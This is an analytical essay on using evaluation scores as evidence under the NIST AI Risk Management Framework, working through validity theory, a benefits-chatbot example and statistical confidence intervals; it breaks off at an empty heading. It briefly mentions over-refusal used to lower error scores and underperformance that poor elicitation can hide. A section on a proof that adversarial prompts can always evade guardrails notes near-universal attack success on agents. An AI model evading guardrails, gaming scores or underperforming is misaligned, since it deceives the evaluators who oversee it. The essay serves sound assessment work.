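# Evaluation scores as evidence for risk-management claims under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

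## What the NIST framework asks measurement to show

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to managing the risks of AI systems, for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required. NIST's programme web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes an open drafting process under the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, with a public request for information, several drafts for comment and workshops. The official text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is about forty pages long and applies to any sector and any kind of AI system. Its use is voluntary,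 although some laws refer to it.

An organisation that follows the framework makes claims, such as that a system is reliable or that the remaining risk is acceptable, and often supports them with scores. A score is the number that an evaluation yields, such as the share of exam questions a system answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses. Many scores come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that testers use to compare many systems. A threshold is a value that the organisation says the score must reach, or stay under, for the system to pass. NIST itself mostly uses the term "metrics", and under one heading it uses "benchmarks" loosely, for anything one might compare with a system's benefits and costs.

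NIST uses the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for the work of checking an AI system. In engineering, verification usually means checking a system against its specification. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that the system meets the requirements of a particular intended use. TEVV covers much more than running benchmarks. It begins at the design stage, with checks on the assumptions behind the data and the measurements, and continues after release, when staff track incidents, retest the system and recalibrate it. NIST says the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it.

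### Risk, functions and characteristics

NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. It adapts this definition from an international standard and does not prescribe a formula. Risk analysts commonly use R = p × m, where p is the probability of a harmful event and m is the magnitude of the harm, and then add up the products for different events. Even under this crude formula, one score covers very little of a risk. Suppose a chatbot complies with 2% of harmful requests in a test. If real users make ten similar requests a month, it will comply about once every five months. If they make a million, it will comply 20,000 times a month. The score is 2% in both cases, and it does not measure m, the harm that each answer does.

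The framework divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers policies, responsibilities and the culture of the organisation, and applies across the other three. Under MAP, the organisation works out what the system is for, who will use it, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. Under MEASURE, it analyses, tests for and tracks the risks identified under MAP. Under MANAGE, it uses the results to rank the risks, decide whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept them, and decide whether the system should go ahead. MAP strongly affects what evaluation scores cover, because an organisation is unlikely to test for a risk it has not listed.

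NIST also names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it
- safe: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger
- secure and resilient: it resists attacks and recovers from mishaps
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results
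- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it works and what its outputs mean
- privacy-enhanced: it guards against intrusion and leaves people some control over what others learn about them
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisations behind it deal with discrimination and other harmful bias

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It warns that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which rules out averaging scores across them, because high accuracy does not offset a privacy failure. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy. Measurement can reveal such a trade-off and its size, but in NIST's view, how to resolve it depends on the values at stake in the setting.

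### Revision and renaming

Version 1.0 of the framework was still current in early December 2026, and NIST was revising it. In a notice above its *Executive Summary* (2023) in the framework's online edition, NIST says the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No draft of the revision appears to be public. The instruction appears to affect parts of the GOVERN function, which has a category on workforce diversity, more than the parts of the framework about testing. The passages on fairness and the environmental cost of AI models could still change, and NIST describes the deletions as only some of its tasks under the plan. A minor revision would be numbered 1.1 and a major one 2.0, so anyone who claims to follow the framework would do well to name the version.

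The vocabulary around the framework has changed. In late September 2026 a presidential order renamed AI "super intelligence" (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026). The federal government now uses the term for AI in general, though some experts call it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). By October, NIST's centre for evaluating advanced AI had changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a guide the centre wrote with the two federal security agencies. In November the centre asked for public comment on a draft about evaluation methods, announced in *Towards Best Practices for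 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "SI" is the new abbreviation for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using it. The framework has kept its old name, even on NIST's topic page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Here "AI" keeps its ordinary meaning and covers whatever federal documents now call super intelligence.

### Subcategories that ask for a record

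The four functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome in a sentence or two, as if the organisation had already achieved it. An organisation could plausibly offer an evaluation score, or documentation about one, as evidence for 13 of the subcategories. Ten of those 13 do not require the system itself to be good.

| Subcategory | What the organisation does | Where a score could come in |
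|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Decides how much risk it will accept, and writes this down | Nowhere directly; this supplies the limit for later comparisons |
| MAP 2.3 | Identifies and records the scientific considerations behind its tests, including experimental design, choice of data and construct validation | The record gives reasons for believing the score |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Picks metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records the risks it will not or cannot measure | A benchmark may be one of the metrics |
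| MEASURE 1.3 | Involves independent assessors, or in-house experts who were not front-line developers, in regular assessments | These people run or review the test |
| MEASURE 2.1 | Records its test sets, metrics and tools | The record accompanies the score |
| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluates security and resilience, and records the evaluation | The share of attacks that succeed, for instance |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Evaluates fairness and bias, and records the results | The gap in error rates between groups, for instance |
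| MEASURE 2.13 | Evaluates whether its own metrics and TEVV processes work, and records the findings | The score is itself under examination |
| MEASURE 3.2 | Considers how to track risks that existing techniques measure badly or not at all | Probably nowhere, since no good metric exists |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed | One input to the decision |

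Seven of the ten subcategories call for a written record, in some cases after a decision or an evaluation. The others concern who takes part (MEASURE 1.3), what the organisation has considered (MEASURE 3.2) and whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1). NIST does not set a level of performance in any of them. A company that tests its hiring software for bias and records a very bad result has done what MEASURE 2.11 describes, although the result should have consequences under MANAGE. So when a supplier states that it has addressed MEASURE 2.7 or 2.11 and attaches a score, the buyer learns that somebody ran an evaluation and kept the result, but neither subcategory determines whether the result was good enough.

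Records of this kind are still useful, and the Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, suggests ways to make them more useful. Like the framework, it is voluntary. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on that function, advises organisations to record the metrics they considered but did not use, and to justify leaving any identified risk unmeasured. An outsider with that record could see whether a company had run five benchmarks and reported only the one with the best result. NIST also suggests asking what incentives the testers have to find risks, and whether they have enough independence and resources to do the job. For security, it recommends red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately attack the system, partly to find mismatches between the performance a developer claims and the system's actual performance.

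### Subcategories that ask for a demonstration

NIST asks the organisation to demonstrate something in only three of the 72 subcategories, MEASURE 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6. All three are about the system in use, so they are much harder to satisfy with a benchmark score.

Under MEASURE 2.3, an organisation has to measure performance or other "assurance criteria", which it may do qualitatively, and demonstrate them for conditions similar to those of deployment. NIST does not say how similar the conditions must be, and a public benchmark that somebody else wrote for general comparison will often be quite unlike the deployment setting. NIST points out in the Playbook that tests on data sets and in simulation do not directly evaluate risks and impacts in real environments, and can only predict them from an approximation of how people will use the system. It advises organisations to document the differences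 between the test and deployment settings. A score reported without those differences lacks the evidence that MEASURE 2.3 is mostly about, which is how the test conditions compare with deployment.

Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and records the limits on how far its results generalise. NIST takes its definitions of both terms from international standards. Validation refers to a specific intended use, so a model may be valid for summarising insurance claims but not for deciding them. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions. A benchmark run has set conditions but usually does not test performance over a period. The reliability of a measurement, by contrast, is the degree to which repeating the test gives the same result. For accuracy, NIST wants realistic test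 sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

The Playbook's guidance on MEASURE 2.5 also covers indirect measures. Developers cannot observe fairness, honesty or "hireability" directly, so they build an indicator and measure that. NIST tells them to show that the indicator measures the concept, a property known as construct validity, and to check whether results carry over to other conditions. It also tells them to report how much results vary, for example with confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values around a score.

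MEASURE 2.6, on safety, is the most demanding. It has three parts: the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly when somebody pushes it beyond the limits of its knowledge. The middle part is in effect an inequality:

residual risk ≤ risk tolerance

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Under MANAGE, NIST also defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks, so it is a total across many possible harms. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that the organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. The two can be compared only if they are expressed in the same terms, and a percentage of test items is not a quantity of risk. A refusal rate of 98% could help the organisation estimate residual risk, but the organisation would also need to know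 how often dangerous requests arrive, what its other safeguards catch and how bad the remaining failures are.

Testing before release would not provide all the evidence either. NIST expects safety metrics to reflect real-time monitoring and how quickly staff respond to system failures, which an organisation can only measure fully once it is operating the system or rehearsing a failure. The Playbook adds stress tests, tests under conditions like those of past accidents, and ongoing comparison of the findings with the organisation's risk tolerance.

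### Who sets the pass mark

NIST leaves the choice of metrics for each trustworthiness characteristic, and "the precise threshold values for those metrics", to human judgment. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, because it considers acceptable risk to depend heavily on context and the particular use. It says organisations should follow existing limits set by law, their sector or their profession, and "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves where there are none.

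In a hypothetical case, a hospital and the maker of a health app test the same chatbot and find that it recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of every 500 answers. The hospital accepts up to 1 in 100, because a pharmacist reads every answer before anyone acts on it. The app maker's limit is 1 in 10,000, because its customers act on the answers directly. The same result therefore meets the hospital's limit but not the app maker's, and neither has misapplied the framework. A reader who sees only "within our risk tolerance, in line with the NIST AI RMF" cannot tell which of the two limits was used.

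This design is defensible because the framework covers everything from video compression to medical decisions, and no single error rate could suit them all. NIST intended from the start to offer a catalogue of outcomes that organisations could adapt. It says that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", that they need not form an ordered series of steps, and that an organisation may work with only some of the subcategories. But this freedom also means that a company could choose its tolerance after seeing its score. MAP 1.5 calls for a written tolerance but does not say when the company must write it, so an outsider needs to see the date on the document to rule this out.

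NIST comes closest to setting an absolute limit in a passage on priorities. It writes that where a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples are imminent significant impacts, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks. NIST sets no numerical threshold for any of these, so deciding whether a system has reached that point is again a matter of judgment.

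### The measurement problems that NIST lists

The NIST framework lists several difficulties with the measurements it calls for, including that experts do not agree on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. NIST warns that an institution developing a metric may inadvertently build in factors unrelated to the underlying harm. People can game a measurement, oversimplify it or come to rely on it in unexpected ways, and it may hide differences between the groups that a system affects. The Playbook adds that classical measures average across test cases, and that looking instead for pockets of serious failure can make risk management more reliable.

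Measurement is also difficult because the organisation that tests a system is frequently not the one that uses it. The developer's metrics may not match the deployer's, and the developer may not disclose how it measured. The timing of a test matters, since some risks are dormant early on and grow as the system and its uses change. Systems that replace human work need a human baseline for comparison, which NIST acknowledges is hard to construct when machines do the task differently. Measurements in a controlled setting "may yield important insights pre-deployment", in NIST's words, but may differ from the risks that emerge in operation.

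NIST states that an inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low. So a company that has no usable test for a hazard cannot treat the absence of bad results as evidence that the risk is low. NIST asks the company, under MEASURE 1.1 and 3.2, to record the gap and consider other ways of tracking the risk.

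## The steps between a score and a claim about trustworthiness

Suppose a public agency wants to release a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, disability payments and similar support. Staff ask it 500 test questions, and benefits experts find 3 seriously wrong answers, meaning answers that could cost somebody money they are entitled to. That is 0.6%, below the agency's limit of 1%, so the agency reports that the risk is within its tolerance and that the chatbot is trustworthy.

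All that the experts observed was 3 wrong answers. The agency inferred the rest, in five steps:

A system that advises claimants might make 3 errors on a 500-question test. Getting from that score to a claim that the system is trustworthy takes five steps. The score is first used to estimate the error rate on similar questions, and that rate is then used to judge the quality of the system's advice. The quality of the advice is used to predict how the system will behave with real claimants, and that prediction is used to estimate the residual risk. Finally, the residual risk is judged to be within tolerance, and the system is called trustworthy on that basis.

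### What the agency has to assume

To infer an error rate on similar questions, the agency has to assume that its 500 questions are a fair sample of some larger set, such as everything residents asked the helpline last year, and that the experts marked the answers correctly. Even with a fair sample, 3 errors in 500 could occur by chance if the true error rate were above 1%. The inference fails if the developer trained the chatbot on the test questions, because the score then partly reflects memorized answers. It also fails if the 500 questions are slight rewordings of only 50.

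The agency wants to know whether the chatbot gives sound advice on benefits, which is a construct. Treating the score as a measure of it assumes that the questions cover what sound advice consists of, and that the marking rewards sound advice and nothing else. Suppose the chatbot replied to 250 of the questions by telling the resident to ring the office. None of those replies is seriously wrong, but 3 errors in the 250 real answers is 1.2%, which is over the limit. Automated marking can make this worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that deciding to automate creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. A program can check a payment amount against an answer key more easily than it can judge whether a vague but true answer led somebody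 to miss a deadline.

Next, the agency assumes that real use will resemble the test. But claimants may type fragments, leave out details of their circumstances and ask follow-up questions. Benefit rates change every year, and the supplier may replace the underlying model. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) say in a NIST report on monitoring that measurement after deployment is necessary to confirm that a system works as expected in the real world, and to track unforeseen outputs and drift.

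To estimate residual risk, the agency needs figures from outside the test. At a rate of 0.6%, 40,000 questions a month would produce 240 seriously wrong answers. If caseworkers catch 200 of them, 40 remain, and the harm depends on whether the affected households lose a small sum or their tenancy. The agency also assumes that wrong advice is the only harm worth counting. A fault that exposed claimants' medical details would make the estimate too low without changing the score.

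Finally, the agency compares the risk with its tolerance. The 1% limit applies only to test answers. The agency's risk tolerance might be that no more than 10 households a month lose a payment because of the chatbot. If all 40 uncaught errors led to a lost payment, the chatbot would exceed that tolerance even though it comfortably passed the test. A chatbot well within the tolerance for wrong advice might still be insecure or unfair, so meeting that tolerance would not be enough to call it "trustworthy".

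A conclusion that depends on several assumptions can be weak even when each assumption is fairly plausible. Someone who is 90% confident in each of the five steps, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 59% confident in all of them together (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). These numbers are only illustrative, because the steps are not independent and nobody has good figures for them.

### Validity theory

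Psychologists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in their 1955 article *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Testers at the time often validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome they already accepted as the standard, such as later success in a job, but they had no such outcome for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that testers set out a "nomological network" of expected relationships between the construct (the trait being measured), other constructs and things people can observe, and then check whether the scores fit.

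A small network for the chatbot might contain three predictions. If the test measures knowledge of benefit rules, scores should fall when engineers remove the rulebook from the documents the chatbot consults, rise after a correct update, and stay about the same when testers rephrase the questions. A failed prediction does not by itself show whether the test fails to measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or somebody ran the experiment badly.

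Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened this idea in work published in 1989 and 1995. He treated validity as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation and use of a score, and named two general threats to it. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, as the benefits test would if it had no questions about appeals. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something else affects the scores, such as experts marking long answers more kindly. Messick also considered the social consequences of testing, mainly as evidence about these two faults. If the chatbot passes and one group of claimants then loses payments, the agency has a reason to check whether its questions left out that group's circumstances.

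Michael Kane's argument-based approach, developed from the early 1990s and set out at length in 2013, is closest to the chain above. Kane tells testers to write down every inference between the performance and the decision, then look for evidence for each, starting with the most doubtful. The usual inferences run from the performance to a score, from the score to expected results on the whole range of similar tasks, from those results to performance outside the test, and from that performance to a decision. An ambitious interpretation requires more evidence than a modest one. A regulator or buyer can ask for the written argument and see which inferences lack evidence.

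Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected much of this tradition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. Correlations, good arguments and good consequences do not make a test valid, though they may be worth having.

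This standard is hard for the terms used in AI risk management to meet. Knowledge of the benefit rules may well meet it, since engineers can change what the chatbot knows and see whether the score changes. Trustworthiness as a whole probably does not, because NIST's seven characteristics can vary separately, and it is hard to see what single property of a chatbot would cause good scores on privacy, fairness and security together. Kane's approach seems more useful for deciding whether to deploy a system, because it deals with decisions and the agency can use it without settling what trustworthiness is. But Borsboom and colleagues give a good reason to be suspicious of a supplier who sells a single "trust score".

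### Claims about a criterion and claims about a construct

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply validity theory to AI. They start from Cronbach and Meehl's statement that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They therefore begin with the claim someone wants to make and determine whether it is about a criterion or a construct. They call anything that can be measured directly a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. Mathematical reasoning is a construct because it can't be measured directly.

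Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Somebody might conclude from this that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second claim goes much further beyond the same evidence, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and solving Olympiad problems is little evidence of either. The researchers require more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured.

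They separate several kinds of validity that Messick had combined. The table gives the main ones, applied to the benefits chatbot.

| Kind of validity | What it means | What the agency would check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers all the relevant cases | Whether the 500 questions include appeals, overpayments and changes of address |
| Criterion | The score agrees with, or predicts, an accepted outside standard | Whether versions with more test errors also lead to more wrongly missed payments |
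| Convergent | The score agrees with other measures of the same construct | Whether caseworkers who review the advice independently rank the versions in the same order |
| Discriminant | The score does not track things that ought to be separate | Whether longer or more polite answers get better marks regardless of content |
| External | The result holds with other people, inputs and settings | Whether the error rate is similar for residents who write in their second language |
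| Consequential | The effects of using the test are acceptable | Whether a bonus for low error rates leads the supplier to make the chatbot refuse more questions |

Convergent and discriminant validity are both parts of construct validity. With only one chatbot and one score, the agency cannot establish either by correlation, because a correlation requires several systems or versions. Organisations that test a single product just before release have the same problem.

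Some claims require fewer of these steps. Salaudeen and colleagues regard construct and criterion validity as trivially satisfied when the claim is about the criterion that the testers measured. Such a claim still needs content validity, plus external validity if it is meant to hold in a different setting. If the agency uses its test to predict some other measurable outcome, such as successful appeals, criterion validity matters most. A test that predicts the outcome well can be valid for that purpose even when nobody agrees on what construct underlies it.

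Claims about constructs are much harder to support. They require convergent and discriminant evidence, evidence that the parts of the test relate to each other as the parts of the construct should, and a nomological network, which Salaudeen and colleagues say is still missing for AI constructs. The agency could use a well-built test to support the claim "Our chatbot makes serious errors on fewer than 1% of questions drawn from last year's helpline records," which is about a criterion, whereas "Our chatbot is safe" is a claim about a construct. Many risk-management statements give evidence for the first kind of claim but conclude with the second.

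In a footnote, Salaudeen and colleagues add that a perfectly measured property can still lead to an invalid claim if the pass mark does not fit the context or the actual consequences of mistakes. They give no formula for how much evidence is enough, and they describe their own ratings in a worked example on a science benchmark as subjective. Two competent reviewers could therefore use the method and disagree, although they would know which inference they disagreed about.

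### What a score can settle

None of this makes scores useless, and there are three jobs that they do well.

The most important use of a score is to refute claims. Suppose the chatbot had given 20 seriously wrong answers to the 500 questions. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would make about 5 errors on this test and almost never 20, so the claim that its error rate is under 1% on such questions would be very hard to maintain. Claims that something never happens are even easier to refute. If the supplier says that the chatbot never reveals one claimant's details to another, a single confirmed case refutes the claim.

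Scores are also good for detecting change. An agency that runs the same questions on every new version will notice if errors go from 3 to 14 after an update. Even if the questions are unrepresentative, they are the same for both versions, so much of the distortion cancels out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders when they compare systems, and notes that automated tests can be particularly valuable as a baseline or for screening. The comparison becomes unreliable if the developer has tuned the new version to the test, and uninformative once the best systems all score near the top, which evaluators call saturation.

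Third, a pass can show conformity with a narrow enough requirement. If the contract requires the chatbot to give no more than 5 seriously wrong answers to a named set of 500 questions under stated conditions, a chatbot that gives 3 under those conditions complies. The claim is what was measured, so the only thing left to infer is that the markers graded the answers correctly.

A pass still supports much less than a failure refutes. A critic needs only correct marking and questions that fall within the claim to reject "under 1% on questions like these", while the agency needs all five steps to get from a pass to "trustworthy". A pass also gives no evidence about faults that the test doesn't cover. If the chatbot misstates the deadline for appeals and the test has no questions about appeals, the chatbot will pass just as often with this fault as without it, even if the agency adds another 5,000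 questions of the same kind.

A supplier can contest a failure by arguing that the answer key is wrong or that the experts misread the rules. Those objections are specific enough to investigate, but there is no obvious limit to the ways a chatbot that passes might still be unsafe.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a high score is the bad result. A model that succeeds at a hacking task has shown that it can do the task, but one that fails may simply have been given poor prompts or denied useful tools. Evaluators call the work of drawing out what a model can do "capability elicitation", and the network warns that without it they risk badly misjudging a model's abilities. A company that offers a low score as evidence of safety should therefore be able to show how hard its testers tried to draw out the ability.

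### NIST's open questions and draft guidance

NIST's evaluation staff treat most of these issues as unsolved. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the centre then called CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman list 21 open questions about measuring AI. They write that many current evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid.

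Their questions fall into three groups. The first is about validity and includes how evaluators can establish construct validity, how sensitive results are to the choice of prompt, and how well pre-deployment tests predict later risks and impacts. The second is about interpretation and covers how to express uncertainty, what human performance to compare a system with, and what to report. The third is about measurement in the field, where Keller and colleagues say that evaluations after deployment are necessary but often neglected. Nearly every step the agency took with its chatbot corresponds to something on this list. The agency's conclusion may still be true, but the agency cannot cite a settled method that justifies the whole chain of steps.

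The centre's draft guidance covers a smaller area. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of 30 January 2026, it asked for comments on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and AI agents with automated benchmarks. (An agent is a system that takes actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as producing text.) The draft has three stages:

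1. Define the objective of the evaluation and select benchmarks that fit it.
2. Design the test procedure, run it, and look for bugs.
3. Analyse the results and report them, with suitable qualifications on any claims.

NIST states in the announcement that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". It presents them as a common instrument that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, and expects to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft concentrates on what models can do, though NIST thinks many of the practices also apply to other properties such as robustness. A table in the draft separates evaluations that suit automated benchmarks from those that require other methods. NIST also cautions in the draft that a statistical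 analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, which can shift results. An error margin around the chatbot's 0.6% could therefore be too narrow even if it is calculated correctly.

The Princeton University researchers support the draft but think it should cover reliability more fully, since the AI RMF puts reliability at the base of trustworthiness. They point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If the benefits chatbot always fails on the same 3 questions, all about appeals, the agency can send appeals to a caseworker, but it can't do this if the chatbot fails on different questions each time. Accuracy also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. The researchers add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but unfit to work alone. Their criticism seems right, and for safety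 claims, the point about the severity of failures is probably more serious than the point about their consistency.

AI 800-2 appears not to have been finalized as of early December 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which based its July guidance partly on the document, linked to the January draft. NIST's list of the centre's updates includes the newer draft on uplift, numbered SP 2400-801 and open for comment until 22 February 2027, but no final version of the benchmark guidance under either numbering scheme. The list is incomplete, so this omission is weak evidence.

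A separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what a deployer such as the agency needs. It introduces a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, using several tests and tools instead of one general benchmark. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST uses the draft to warn about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target. For example, a supplier that optimises its chatbot for the agency's 500 questions may improve the score without improving the advice.

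### The proof about guardrails

A one-time pass is weakest as evidence of security. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from producing forbidden content, and an adversarial prompt is an input written to get past them.

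Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in a later form by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev first considers an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because an attacker can always make a bad prompt longer by adding harmless text. Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker C, which returns 1 when it can verify a proof p of a true statement T. The theorem is that for any checker there is some truth T about the forbidden prompts such that

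C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

Let T be the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. But when n is large, the checker cannot verify T for any of them. Suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, and then outputs that x. The program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and some code of fixed length, so for large n it is far shorter than n bits. If it found a proof, it would output a prompt that only programs longer than n bits can output. That is a contradiction, so it never finds one.

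Vassilev concludes directly from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That step is unconvincing as it stands, because the unprovable truth is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. A chatbot that refuses every input resists every adversarial prompt, and so does one that only lets users choose from a menu of 50 safe questions. Vassilev needs a further premise, roughly that the system must accept open-ended language and that no finite set of rules can sort all harmful requests from harmless ones. Vassilev argues for this premise informally, from the ambiguity of human language, and also cites experiments by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded nearly every time. The conclusion is probably true of ordinary chatbots, but the experiments support it better than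 the theorem does.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. It assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than potential adversarial prompts. Because the number of prompts is finite, a developer could in principle test them all, but Vassilev notes that Earth does not have enough resources to do so. Lower-case letters and spaces alone can form about 10¹⁴³¹ different prompts of 1,000 characters. The number of possible prompts is enough to rule out exhaustive testing, without relying on Gödel.

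Both theorems are about whether evading prompts exist. They do not cover how common such prompts are, how hard they are to find or how much damage they would do, and the proof does not show how to construct them. So the result does not show that the benefits chatbot's risk is above the agency's tolerance. If the agency's testers try 500 attacks and all of them fail, the agency can report that those attacks failed against that version on that date, but not that the chatbot is secure against adversarial prompts in general.

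Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails whenever the testers find one, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev told NIST that the aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. A pass rate on a fixed list of attacks does not measure that cost. A stricter filter may also start to block legitimate questions about disability or debt, and the 0.6% came from a chatbot without that filter, so the agency would have to rerun its 500 benefits questions after each change.

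## Statistical studies of how precise and repeatable scores are

The benefits chatbot gave seriously wrong answers to 3 of 500 questions, or 0.6%. If the agency had drawn a different 500 questions from the same helpline records, it might have found 1 wrong answer, or 6. Statisticians call this variation sampling error and usually report it with a confidence interval. If many testers each drew a fair sample and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate.

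For a proportion p̂ measured on n items, the textbook interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For the chatbot this gives −0.1% to 1.3%, but an error rate cannot be negative. The formula works badly when there are few errors, which is normal in tests for rare and serious failures. An exact method based on the binomial distribution gives about 0.1% to 1.7%. The agency's limit of 1% lies inside that range, so the test does not establish whether the chatbot meets it. More questions would narrow the range, but halving its width takes about four times as many.

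### Which questions, and which run

A language model's score also varies because its answers do. Most models choose each word partly at random, so the chatbot may get a question about overpayments right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats a benchmark score as an estimate that contains both kinds of variation. Let pᵢ be the probability that the chatbot answers question i correctly. If testers run n questions k times each, the variance of the average score is

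B/n + W/(nk)

B is the variance of pᵢ across questions. W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variation between runs of a single question. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the whole expression. Adding questions shrinks both terms, while repeating the same questions shrinks only W/(nk).

Suppose two chatbots both average 80% on a 200-question test. The first always gets the same 160 questions right, while the second has an 80% chance of getting each question right. One run of the test cannot tell them apart, because both will score about 80%. Ten runs easily would, because the second chatbot would miss different questions each time.

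### Two kinds of accuracy

Whether run-to-run variation matters more than the choice of questions depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues define two quantities a score might estimate in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is performance on the larger universe of similar questions that the benchmark could have included.

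The two targets need different intervals. Somebody who only wants to know about these 200 questions has no sampling error from the choice of questions, so B/n drops out and only W/(nk) remains. For generalised accuracy both terms count. The margins for the two imaginary chatbots, in percentage points, are:

| Chatbot | Target | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Benchmark accuracy | 0 | 0 |
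| Steady | Generalised accuracy | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |
| Erratic | Benchmark accuracy | ±5.5 | ±1.8 |
| Erratic | Generalised accuracy | ±5.5 | ±1.8 |

Evaluators commonly divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √n and report the result as the uncertainty in "accuracy", without saying whether they mean benchmark or generalised accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, its summary of AI 800-3, this method gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. For example, the steady chatbot's score on the 200 questions never changes, yet the method gives it an uncertainty of 5.5 points.

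The more serious mistake for risk management is to assume that a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy implies one in generalised accuracy. NIST points out that it may not, so a supplier could truthfully report that its model beat a rival on a benchmark even if there is no good evidence that it would do so on new, similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a contract that names a particular test set. A claim under MEASURE 2.5 that a system is valid for its intended use requires at least generalised accuracy, which still covers only questions like those in the benchmark.

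### The mixed model, term by term

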